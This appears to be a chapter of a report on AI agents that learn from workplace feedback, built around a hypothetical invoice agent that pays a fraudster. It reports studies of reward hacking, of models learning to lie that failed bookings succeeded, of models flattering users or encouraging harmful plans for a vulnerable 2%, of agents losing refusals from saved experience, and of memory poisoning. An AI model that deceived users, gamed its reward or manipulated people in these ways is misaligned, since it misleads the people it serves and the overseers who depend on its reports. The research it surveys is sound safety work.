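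Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly, which shows developers what to fix. This argument is convincing when users notice the problem and their reaction affects the reward. But a programmer who gets an unnecessary question may just answer it. Cursor caught that case because someone had chosen to track the share of edits. The automatic tests before each release had evidently not stopped either behaviour from developing.

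### Slower loops with more human review

In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a slower method at Airbnb, where they work. The "agent" in the title is a human support worker. Forty support workers answered customers with help from an AI system that searched company documents and suggested replies. In each of more than 5,000 cases, the worker saw two suggestions and recorded which was better, whether they would use it and why, which documents were relevant, and what was missing.

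Human reviewers and a language model then compared these labels with what the worker had done. For example, a worker might say that reply A was better but send reply B, or mark a cancellation policy as irrelevant after quoting it to the customer. Before training, automatic filters removed 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

Airbnb had previously collected labels outside live work, using spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and each update took three months. The new process cut this to weeks. These are the results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

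| Measure | Before | After training on offline labels | After training on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

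Roughly half of the improvement came with the old kind of labels. The test cases also came from the live process, giving a model trained on live labels some advantage. People preferred the retrained system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the original's in 33%, and the support workers used the retrained system's suggestions 4.5% more often.

Filtering made a large difference. Without the language-model filter, the share of relevant documents found was 0.670, the same as with offline labels. Training on replies that workers had clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap with cited sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only preferred replies that workers had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and overlap was 0.137, which suggests that workers liked some replies they wouldn't have sent.

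Language models also help evaluate Airbnb's retrained models, and each of the two scoring methods agreed with experts about 80% of the time. If a filtering model and an evaluation model share a blind spot, a bad example could get into the training data and the resulting mistake could pass the test.

NVIDIA's internal assistant answers questions for a workforce of more than 30,000, about 800 of whom use it in a typical week. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,224 ratings in three months, about one for every twenty questions. Of these, 495 were negative. The company's engineers and subject experts then looked for the part of the system that had caused each failure.

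The software had sent some questions to the wrong source. For example, when an employee asked about vacation days in Canada, it searched a calendar of public holidays instead of company policies and gave no answer. A language model flagged 140 routing errors like this, but only 32 were real, so training on the flags without a further check would have treated more than a hundred correct decisions as errors. The paper gives the model's accuracy as 77%, which is also the share of its flags that were false alarms.

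The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples and trained a small model to choose the source. It was right 96% of the time, the same as the much larger model it replaced. It took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26, a small saving on answers that took about 12 seconds. The team trained another small model to rephrase questions before a search, using 5,000 examples that a language model generated from four real errors. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the test examples were generated in the same way.

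Of the 495 complaints, 36 led to training examples. More than nine tenths had other causes, such as a failed document search, which these two fixes didn't address. Shukla and colleagues don't report whether employees gave fewer negative ratings afterwards. They recommend releasing each update to a small group first, watching accuracy, speed and feedback, and keeping a rollback procedure ready.

Microsoft reports larger gains for Skill Optimization, the Foundry feature that Komma and colleagues built. It turns traces into skill files, which a developer reviews before deciding whether to use them. On the company's internal benchmarks, agents improved by 9.2 points on average and by up to 19.9 on questions they hadn't seen. When a team has no scoring method, the software writes one. These scoring methods pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs and would have misled a team in the other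 four. Foundry's optimizer and training options were still in preview in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

### Tracing a false payment

Suppose the invoice agent pays $4,200 to a fraudster after nine months of learning from corrections. The invoice looks like one from the packaging supplier and matches a real order for cartons, but the bank account is new. Three genuine suppliers changed banks during those months, and each time the agent held the invoice and the clerk released it. The finance director wants to know whether those corrections taught the agent to ignore a change of account.

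To investigate a payment made by an agent, the company needs a record of exactly which version made it, including the weights, the memory store and the instructions. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* recommends freezing the version in use, testing that exact version and only then approving its release. The company can then trace the payment to a specific version and its test results.

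The company also needs a log of the decision itself, and the law may require it to keep some of that log. For every answer, NVIDIA's assistant records the question, any rephrasing, the documents it found and the text given to the model. A separate database holds users' ratings and their reasons. But company policy restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which limited what Shukla and colleagues could analyse. An accounts department that deleted its logs after 30 days to protect suppliers' data would have little record of a correction made eight months earlier.

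#### If the lesson is in a memory store

With good records, the investigators could work backwards from the payment:

1. The log shows which lessons the agent had found when it approved the invoice. One of them reads, "WHEN a known supplier's bank details change, THEN approve if the purchase order matches."
2. The store's history shows when the agent wrote this rule and whether it replaced an older one.
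3. Links to the original episodes lead to the three corrections, with the clerk's name and comments. In each case the clerk had phoned the supplier first, which the software never recorded.
4. The investigators give the same invoice to the same version in a test copy, with and without the rule.

The last step is necessary because an agent can find a lesson without following it. Suppose the agent pays in 17 of 20 runs with the rule and in 3 of 20 without it. The rule then raises the estimated chance of payment from 15% to 85%. If the agent paid in 17 runs either way, something other than the rule would explain the payments. One run of each kind would prove little, because the agent's results vary by chance.

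Foundry creates some of these links in advance. The software that writes a lesson has to quote the trace the lesson came from. A check discards any quotation that isn't in the trace, and any lesson left without quotations. Foundry saves each accepted skill as a version that nobody can edit. These records show where a lesson came from, but not that the evidence supports it. The rule about bank details could quote all three of the clerk's approvals accurately and still be wrong.

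Feedback can't be traced to its source if the agent keeps rewriting its notes and the store saves only the latest version. The agent may have merged the three corrections into a general rule about trusted suppliers, with no record of who each sentence came from.

#### If the lesson is in the weights

If the company trained the model on the corrections, there is no rule to read, but it can still find out when the behaviour changed if it kept the old checkpoints. The investigators give the false invoice to a checkpoint from the middle of the nine months. If that checkpoint puts the invoice on hold, they repeat the test in the middle of the later half, and otherwise in the middle of the earlier half. With 270 nightly checkpoints, halving the range this way takes at most nine rounds.

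This search assumes that the agent changed its behaviour once and didn't change back. If the chance of payment rose gradually over two months, no single update is responsible. The search also identifies only an update, not the particular correction behind the change. One night's training in a small accounts department might include 40 invoices, but one of Cursor's updates draws on billions of tokens.

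The most direct way to measure the influence of one correction z is to train the model again without it:

effect of z = P(payment after training on everything) − P(payment after training without z)

Testing 3,000 corrections like this would take 3,000 training runs, so researchers have developed cheaper estimates. One method uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make an output more likely. If the gradient for a correction points in a similar direction to the gradient for the false payment, learning the correction also made the payment more likely. The estimate is

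score(z) = Σ ηₜ × gₜ(payment) · gₜ(z)

The sum covers every update t that used the correction, ηₜ is the size of the training step and the dot means multiplying the gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose that a model had only two weights and used each correction once, with η = 0.01:

| | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False payment | (2, 1) | – |
| Clerk releases an invoice with a new bank account | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.01 × (3 + 0.5) = 0.035 |
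| Clerk tells the agent to hold a duplicate invoice | (−1, 1) | 0.01 × (−2 + 1) = −0.010 |

The score approximates the change in the logarithm of the payment's probability, so the first correction made the payment about 3.5% more likely than before. That increase alone could hardly explain the loss. But 200 corrections with a score of 0.01 each would add up to 2, enough to raise a probability of 5% to about 37%. The answer to the finance director might then be that many small approvals, most of them correct, had contributed.

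These estimates can be wrong because the formula treats each training step as tiny and ignores how an early correction changes the effect of later ones. The company can check a ranking by removing the top 20 corrections and training again. If the estimate predicts a fall in the chance of payment from 85% to 30%, but retraining lowers it only to 75%, the ranking has missed most of the cause. Neither Jackson and colleagues nor Shukla and colleagues report tracing a mistake through a model's weights to the feedback behind it. NVIDIA's 108 false alarms concerned the much easier problem of whether a question had gone to the wrong source.

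### Removing a lesson

If the rule about bank details is in a memory store, the clerk can delete it or add the condition "after someone has phoned the supplier". The company also has to find any entries that the agent derived from the rule and repeat the test with the false invoice. The company should archive a copy of the original rule where the agent can't search it, because otherwise the correction destroys the evidence.

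Weights offer several options, each with a drawback:

| Method | What it does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an old checkpoint | Removes the lesson if the checkpoint is older than the lesson | Also removes everything the agent has learned since |
| Train again without the corrections | Rebuilds the model from the remaining feedback | Takes time and requires complete records |
| Train on counterexamples | Makes the agent more likely to hold such invoices | May hide the habit in familiar cases and leave it in others |
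| Delete an adapter | Removes a separate set of added weights | Removes every lesson in that adapter |

Retraining without the clerk's three corrections is the most thorough option, but even that may not remove all their effects, because many systems train on the agent's own work. After the agent learned to approve changed accounts, its later approvals became training data. Those approvals would remain in the data, along with any reactions from clerks who had stopped checking bank details because the agent always accepted them.

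The agent may also relearn the rule in the next round of training if the three original corrections are still in the data. Some systems reuse old feedback. For example, Airbnb got better results by mixing old and new labels, and the CLaaS service uses each conversation in several updates.

A rollback has to restore both the agent's weights and its memory. If the company restores last month's checkpoint but keeps this month's notes, the older model will read rules that the faulty version wrote. A rollback also doesn't recover the $4,200 or any other payment the agent made under the same rule, so the department would have to search the log for every invoice with a changed account.

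After removing the lesson, the department should test the agent on more than the original invoice. It could change the supplier's name, the amount and the wording of the bank notice to see whether the agent has become cautious only about that one case. It should also include genuine account changes that someone has confirmed by phone, since an agent that puts all of those on hold would create a new queue for the clerk.

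## How feedback can teach the wrong lesson

The clerk was right to release all three invoices with new bank accounts, but the agent learned a rule from the feedback that cost the company $4,200. The feedback included the approvals but not the phone calls that made them safe. Similar gaps between the feedback people give and what an agent should learn can lead it to flatter its users or become careless, even when everyone means well.

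### Learning to please

A rating shows how a person feels about a response when they rate it, but the response's quality also depends on things they can't see yet. Suppose the clerk asks whether the month's accounts are ready for the finance director. The clerk would probably give a thumbs-up to "Yes, everything balances" but may not give one to "There's an unexplained difference of $900", although the second answer is more useful. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users or flatter them against good judgment.

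*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training increases this tendency when flattering answers are over-represented among those with a high reward. In the usual mathematical model of such training, an answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose that in doubtful cases the agent says everything balances 40% of the time. This answer gets a reward of 0.7, and the honest one gets 0.6:

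| β | Share of reassuring answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 20 | 83% |

A slight preference among the people giving ratings can become a strong habit in the agent. To prevent this, the paper proposes limiting how much training can increase agreement.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no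 pre-release test for flattery and released the update based on the users' reaction.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial users are happy. Counting approvals in a limited release could not have caught this fault, because the trial users approved of the model. Because the release combined several changes, the case also doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

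In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave a better rating. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users' harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and encourage their plans, while treating everyone else normally.

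Invented ratings show why such a small group is enough:

| Behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.690 |
| Encouraging with everyone | −0.80 | 0.90 | −0.766 |
| Encouraging only with the 2% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.704 |

Targeting the 2% gives the highest average. The gain is only 0.014, so a company that watched its average rating would hardly notice it.

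The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users, so developers would have to inspect conversations from the training. However, the researchers designed the simulated users' weaknesses, and they call one of their set-ups unrealistic.

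### What later studies found about flattery

AI models still commonly flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated flattering answers more highly even though these answers harmed their judgment. The 2026 journal version reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found flattery in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

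It is less clear that ratings are the main cause of flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. Before training on people's preferences, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery came from the text used in initial training and the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

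In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and in many of those cases the user was right. The researchers did this work at Meta, which also trains chatbots on users' reactions.

Both studies weaken the claim that human approval always teaches flattery. But they used preference data collected in advance, whereas OpenAI added ratings from people using its product, and Williams and colleagues retrained their model on reactions to its latest answers. An agent that learns on the job is more like the last two cases.

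Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two sources of flattery that don't require user ratings. The first is the instructions given to an automatic judge used in training. A small model trained this way showed about three points more inappropriate agreement when the instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down. The second is a profile of the user. In tests of 14 models, putting one directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. An agent with a memory store may build such a profile itself.

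If an agent has memory, a single instance of flattery can also affect its later answers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes this as a long-term reliability problem, because a user's claim can influence an answer without the user repeating it.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested how saving a user's doubtful claim affects an agent's later answers, using 16 models. A simulated user made the claim in one chat, then asked related questions in a new chat. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim more authoritatively than the user had.

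That difference may arise partly because an agent that believes a claim is also more likely to save it. But editing the note reduced failures more than correcting the agent in conversation did, so the note itself contributes to them. With one model, editing the note cut failures on related questions from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in another. A strong instruction not to save such claims removed the extra failures, but an agent that saves nothing can't learn from the clerk. Newer models did better overall. In one of the agent programs, GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs and GPT-6-Sol in 15%.

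### When people are wrong or disagree

An agent's model won't reliably resist a mistaken correction. When Yang and colleagues disputed their finished models' correct answers, the models switched to wrong ones 43% to 68% of the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Kim and Khashabi in which casual feedback swayed models more than formal criticism, even when the casual feedback included no reason. So an offhand "no, that's the wrong account" from the clerk may be enough to make the agent abandon a correct answer.

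With several partners, the result depends on how training combines their feedback. Suppose ten clerks share the invoice agent. When a supplier's bank account changes, six of them approve the invoice if the order matches, and four insist on a phone call first. If each clerk rates one approval, the average reward is

(6 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 10 = +0.2

Holding the invoice earns −0.2, so an agent that maximises reward learns to approve every time. It applies the choice of a 60% majority to all ten clerks, and in this case the majority is wrong. Behavioural cloning would instead copy the split and approve about 60% of such invoices, unless the model could identify which clerk it was working for.

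A single person can outvote everyone else by giving more feedback. Suppose that only one clerk skips the phone call, but that clerk handles most of the changed accounts:

| | Corrections per month | Share of all corrections | Share if each clerk counts at most 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk who says "approve" | 60 | 62.5% | 12.2% |
| Nine clerks who say "hold", 4 times each | 36 | 37.5% | 87.8% |

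Approving has an average reward of +0.25 without the limit and −0.76 with it. Nie and colleagues use a similar limit at Meta, where no AI character may supply more than 3% of the selected conversations, however popular it is. In a shared memory store where each new note replaces the old one, the agent may instead follow whoever corrected it last.

Silence from satisfied people can also skew the feedback an agent receives. If nine clerks like a rule and say nothing, while the tenth objects every time, all the recorded feedback is negative.

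The preference collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied show how much the choice of teachers can matter. These figures are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Who gave the preferences | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
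| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

A model trained on feedback from the website's visitors would learn to support users who were in the wrong, while one trained on feedback from the annotators in five countries would learn, if anything, to disagree with them. The groups also saw different examples and instructions, so the difference may not be due only to who the people were. They weren't teaching a working agent, so this is only indirect evidence about colleagues who disagree.

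Asking several people to confirm a correction is a common safeguard. If three clerks are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who share working conditions may also share errors, which checks for agreement then miss. Suppose that the clerks are wrong 40% of the time on the busiest fifth of days and 2.5% of the time otherwise. Each is still wrong 10% of the time on average, but the majority is now wrong in 7.2% of cases. The judge in Wang and colleagues' system has a similar weakness, because several votes from one model are likely to repeat the same mistake.

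Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and a better balance of cases in the training data. Neither would settle whether the accounts department should phone suppliers, because that is a question of company policy. The software could hold conflicting corrections and send them to the person who sets that policy. If both clerks are right about their own suppliers, it could store a separate rule for each clerk's suppliers.

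### Losing caution with experience

An agent may also become less careful even if it never receives a bad correction. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems and save the strategies it learned, without changing the model's weights. They asked it to write harmful code both before it had any saved strategies and afterwards. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

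In the same study, a customer service agent handled 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and its memory now linked refunds with good ratings. The timing is rough because the test used only ten requests at each stage. Still, the result suggests that a single highly rated mistake can change an agent's behaviour after dozens of routine conversations have not. A model retrained on its own work also became less safe, but more gradually.

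Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same problem in seven models whose experience came only from harmless tasks. They also checked whether the longer input alone could explain it, by replacing the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that succeeded:

| Model | No experience | Saved experience | Extra instructions |
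|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent learns from saved experience how to complete tasks, but not when to stop. After a year of ordinary invoices, the accounts agent might have hundreds of notes on processing payments and hardly any on refusing them. Safety fell further when agents retrieved more notes at a time, and didn't recover in runs of more than 800 steps. The models tested are no longer the newest, so the percentages may be out of date.

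*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless personal memories weakened safety in most categories of harmful request. Safety weakened more in systems that stored detailed episodes than in one that stored abstract notes. This conflicts with the earlier finding that original records preserve lessons better than rewritten ones.

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. In Shao and colleagues' coding test, this raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Saving examples of refusals worked better in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. An accounts agent that learned this way might keep a supplier's genuine change of bank account on hold even after the clerk had phoned the supplier.

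Training on the agent's own failures may avoid some of this problem. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), such training cut compliance with requests for help with fraud from 75.0% to 14.1%. In email tasks with hidden malicious instructions, the attack success rate fell from 84.0% to 56.2%, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 11.8% to 37.6%. A 56.2% attack success rate is still too high for an agent that can make payments.

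*SafeEvolve* (2026) compares each proposed set of skills with the previous version on the same tests, including attacks. The accepted updates mostly helped the agent continue its proper task after noticing an attack, although the agent also stopped early slightly more often. The accounts department could similarly make sure every regression test includes invoices that the agent must refuse, because routine invoices alone would not reveal a loss of caution.

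### Defending against deliberate poisoning

Someone may teach the agent a bad lesson on purpose, through false ratings or through text that ends up in its memory store. Researchers have demonstrated both. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested defences with nine models whose memory already contained a mixture of correct and misleading entries. One defence was an instruction to question what the agent retrieved. The other added a tool with which the agent could correct its memory. These are averages of the nine models' unsafe results in the first round:

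| Defence | Answering questions | Working with software tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| Safety instructions | 56% | 72% |
| Safety instructions and a correction tool | 38% | 69% |

The correction tool helped much more in the test that used questions, where the agent could also check its memories by searching the web. It had no such check in the other test. The accounts agent would have a similar problem, because it couldn't use the web to find out whether a supplier had really changed banks. In later rounds, most models also got worse at recognising misleading entries.

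It is therefore safer to stop bad lessons before they enter the store. The department could accept lessons only from signed-in employees, never from text inside an invoice or email. It could hold any lesson that loosens a payment check until a second person confirms it through another channel. Limiting each person's share of the feedback would restrict a hostile user, though not one who controlled many accounts. Recording who taught each lesson would help the department find that person's other entries if one proved bad.

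### When the agent's work shapes the next feedback

Feedback changes the agent's work, and that work changes the feedback that follows. As the agent improves, the clerk may check fewer invoices. If the software treats every invoice without a correction as approved, the mistakes that the clerk misses become examples of good work:

| Month | Mistakes in 1,000 invoices | Share the clerk checks | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes recorded as approved |
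|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |

In these invented figures, the agent makes fewer mistakes each month, but a growing share of them are recorded as approved. In the first month, people correct four mistakes for every one recorded as approved. By the twelfth month, that ratio has reversed, so further training may preserve the remaining mistakes. New employees who learn the job from past entries may also take those mistakes for company practice.

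Xie and colleagues tested a short version of this loop by saving each answer in the agent's memory before the next round. With a simulated user who punished caution and rewarded risky shortcuts, the nine models' average share of unsafe results rose from 75% in the first round to 85% in the second and 88% in the third. The paper's summary gives 71.6% for the first round, but the results for individual models average 75%. Without the biased user, the share rose from 76% to 80% in the second round and stayed there in the third. Most of the increase therefore depended on feedback that favoured the wrong behaviour.

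The software can weaken the loop by treating an invoice as approved only if somebody has opened and checked it. If the clerk catches every mistake in the checked invoices, the training data in the twelfth month would then contain four corrections and no mistakes recorded as approved. The clerk should choose some of the invoices to check at random, because an agent that selects its own work for review will leave out the mistakes it is confident about. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to address such loops.

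Real users may expose some of these errors, as Jackson and colleagues argue about reward hacking in Cursor's coding model. They add that people are much harder to simulate accurately than computers, so training with simulated users introduces its own errors. The experiments in this section also rely heavily on simulated people, some of them designed to reward bad behaviour, and real colleagues may be harder to fool.

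The argument works best when users see the result soon, suffer if it is bad, and can tell what caused it. A programmer whose code doesn't run meets all three conditions. The people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o did not, and their approval helped it get released. Wider use exposed the problem within days, but only because OpenAI looked beyond the update's favourable ratings. Similarly, Cursor's developers later had to track edits to notice reward hacking.

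Longer tasks may help, because users can then judge a complete result. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to become less frequent but clearer. But in the accounts department, a false payment can look correct until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later. By then the agent may have trained on the approval many times, so the software has to connect the complaint to the original invoice and reverse the label.

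## What learning on the job asks of the human partner

When the real supplier asks for its $4,200, a clerk in the accounts department has to find the invoice, tell the agent that approving it was a mistake and explain about the phone calls. The clerk didn't have this work before the agent was introduced, and now has to review the agent's entries, judge them, correct them and sometimes explain why. The clerk or a manager also has to decide which invoices the agent may approve alone.

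### How much time supervision takes

Corrections become rarer as an agent improves, but each check takes as long as before. Suppose the clerk needs 30 seconds to check an invoice and three minutes to correct and explain a mistake. If the clerk checks all 1,000 invoices each month and finds every mistake, the work takes this long:

| Mistakes per month | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
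| 50 | 8.3 hours | 2.5 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 20 | 8.3 hours | 1.0 hour | 9.3 hours |
| 5 | 8.3 hours | 0.3 hours | 8.6 hours |

The agent makes 90% fewer mistakes in the last row than in the first, but the clerk saves only about a fifth of the time. To save more, the clerk has to let some invoices through unchecked. The earlier rule for when an agent should ask a question also works for checks, with one addition. A check is worth its cost if

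p × d × L > c

where d is the chance that the clerk notices the mistake and c is now the cost of the check. At $30 an hour, 30 seconds cost $0.25. If p is 0.5% and d is 80%, checking for a $60 mistake saves $0.24 on average, slightly less than it costs. Checking for a $3,000 mistake saves $12. The agent could therefore handle small invoices alone, while the clerk keeps checking large ones.

The time a person spends controlling a robot is a poor measure of how long they have to watch it. In the TIDE experiment with the screwdriver bit, the person controlled the robot for 3.7% of the time but supervised throughout. If only the time in control mattered, one person could look after about 27 such robots (1/0.037). For the robot that aligned a cloth, which needed a person 65.3% of the time, the same calculation gives about 1.5.

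Even these limits are too generous, because several robots may need help at once. Suppose one person looks after ten robots, each needing help 3.7% of the time, independently of the others. When one robot needs help, there is a 29% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. With 27 robots, the chance is 62%. A robot folding a towel can wait, but one about to knock over a mug can't. Somebody also has to notice the problem, unless the robot can reliably detect it and stop.

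The operator at the motor factory in Pohang only had to load and unload the robot at regular intervals, but still forgot the cables twice. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research to argue that adding agents to a team demands more thought and coordination from its human members.

### Why rarer mistakes are harder to catch

If 5% of invoices are wrong, a clerk who checks one every 30 seconds will come across a mistake about every ten minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, mistakes will be more than eight hours apart on average, and each correct invoice gives the clerk a little more reason to trust the next. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to see, because the agent has learned to avoid the obvious ones. The false invoice, for example, matched a real order.

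*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites older studies in which people trusted automated systems too much and accepted their wrong answers. It also cites evidence that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. HCAMag's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss*, a trade-press summary of research, lists confidence in AI among the strongest predictors of whether office workers examine its output critically. Checking a reliable tool less closely could be sensible, but it leaves workers especially unprepared for its most serious mistakes.

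### What a fall in corrections can mean

Suppose the clerk corrected 40 invoices in January but only 16 in June. The agent may have improved, or the clerk may have stopped paying attention:

| Per 1,000 invoices | January | June, better agent | June, less attentive clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the agent | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Share the clerk catches | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Corrections | 40 | 16 | 16 |
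| Mistakes that get through | 10 | 4 | 34 |

The number of corrections is the same in both versions of June, so it can't show which one is true, but a spot check can. A second person picks 200 invoices at random from the 984 that the clerk left unchanged and examines them carefully. On average, this person will find about one mistake if the agent has improved and seven if the clerk has become careless. If the department investigates whenever the spot check finds three or more, it will notice the careless clerk about 98% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the second person misses nothing.

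The department could also slip 25 invoices with known mistakes into the clerk's queue. An attentive clerk would catch about 20 of them and a careless one about eight. The department could then estimate how many mistakes the agent made by dividing the number of real corrections by the share of planted mistakes caught. With 16 real corrections, the estimate is 16/0.80 = 20 for the attentive clerk and 16/0.32 = 50 for the careless one. The planted mistakes have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the software must keep the planted invoices out of the payment run and the training data.

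For a robot, trials in which nobody may take over serve the same purpose, because they measure the robot's success regardless of how soon a supervisor would have stepped in.

### Whether people can tell that their feedback helped

The clerk may also have to judge whether an update has improved the agent. Solomon and colleagues tested how well people do this in an online experiment. They analysed results from 280 of the 308 people they recruited, excluding those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections.

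Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants went through the agent's moves and replaced the ones they disagreed with. The software used these corrections to choose among policies trained beforehand, not to train the agent. It picked the policy that agreed most with all of the participant's corrections so far.

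The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. They divided them into four groups, which saw different things after each update:

| Group | Participants | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | The old and new agents on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both agents on a randomly chosen board |
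| Contrasting board | 73 | Both agents on a board where their scores differed most |

The first group had to accept every update, while the other three could keep the old agent. In the first group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards.

People who saw the same board were good at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but poor at noticing when it had got worse overall. They made the right choice in only 42.0% of those cases, worse than chance, while people who saw the contrasting board were right in 72.7% of them. The contrasting-board group's final agents also scored highest, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group without demonstrations.

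The demonstration on the same board was less useful, but people who saw it felt more strongly that it showed how their feedback had changed the agent. An accounts department that showed the clerk the packaging supplier's old invoice, now correctly approved, might therefore leave the clerk satisfied but no better informed. An invoice that the new version handles differently, such as one from a supplier whose price already includes delivery, would be more useful.

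Such contrasts were easy to find in the experiment because the game had a scoring rule. An office would have to search for invoices on which the two versions disagree and ask someone which version was right. A single striking example can also mislead, since an update that helps in most cases may fail badly in one. The participants were not experts in the task, and Solomon and colleagues caution that professionals may respond differently.

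### How people and agents adapt to each other

People change how they work with an agent as the agent changes, like the players in the card game. Researchers call this "co-learning" when both partners learn. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews studies of it published before January 2024. In one definition the paper discusses, the partners alternate between two stages, first adapting to the task and each other, then keeping what works by communicating about it. A clerk might learn to add "for this supplier only" to a correction, and the agent might learn to ask when those words are missing.

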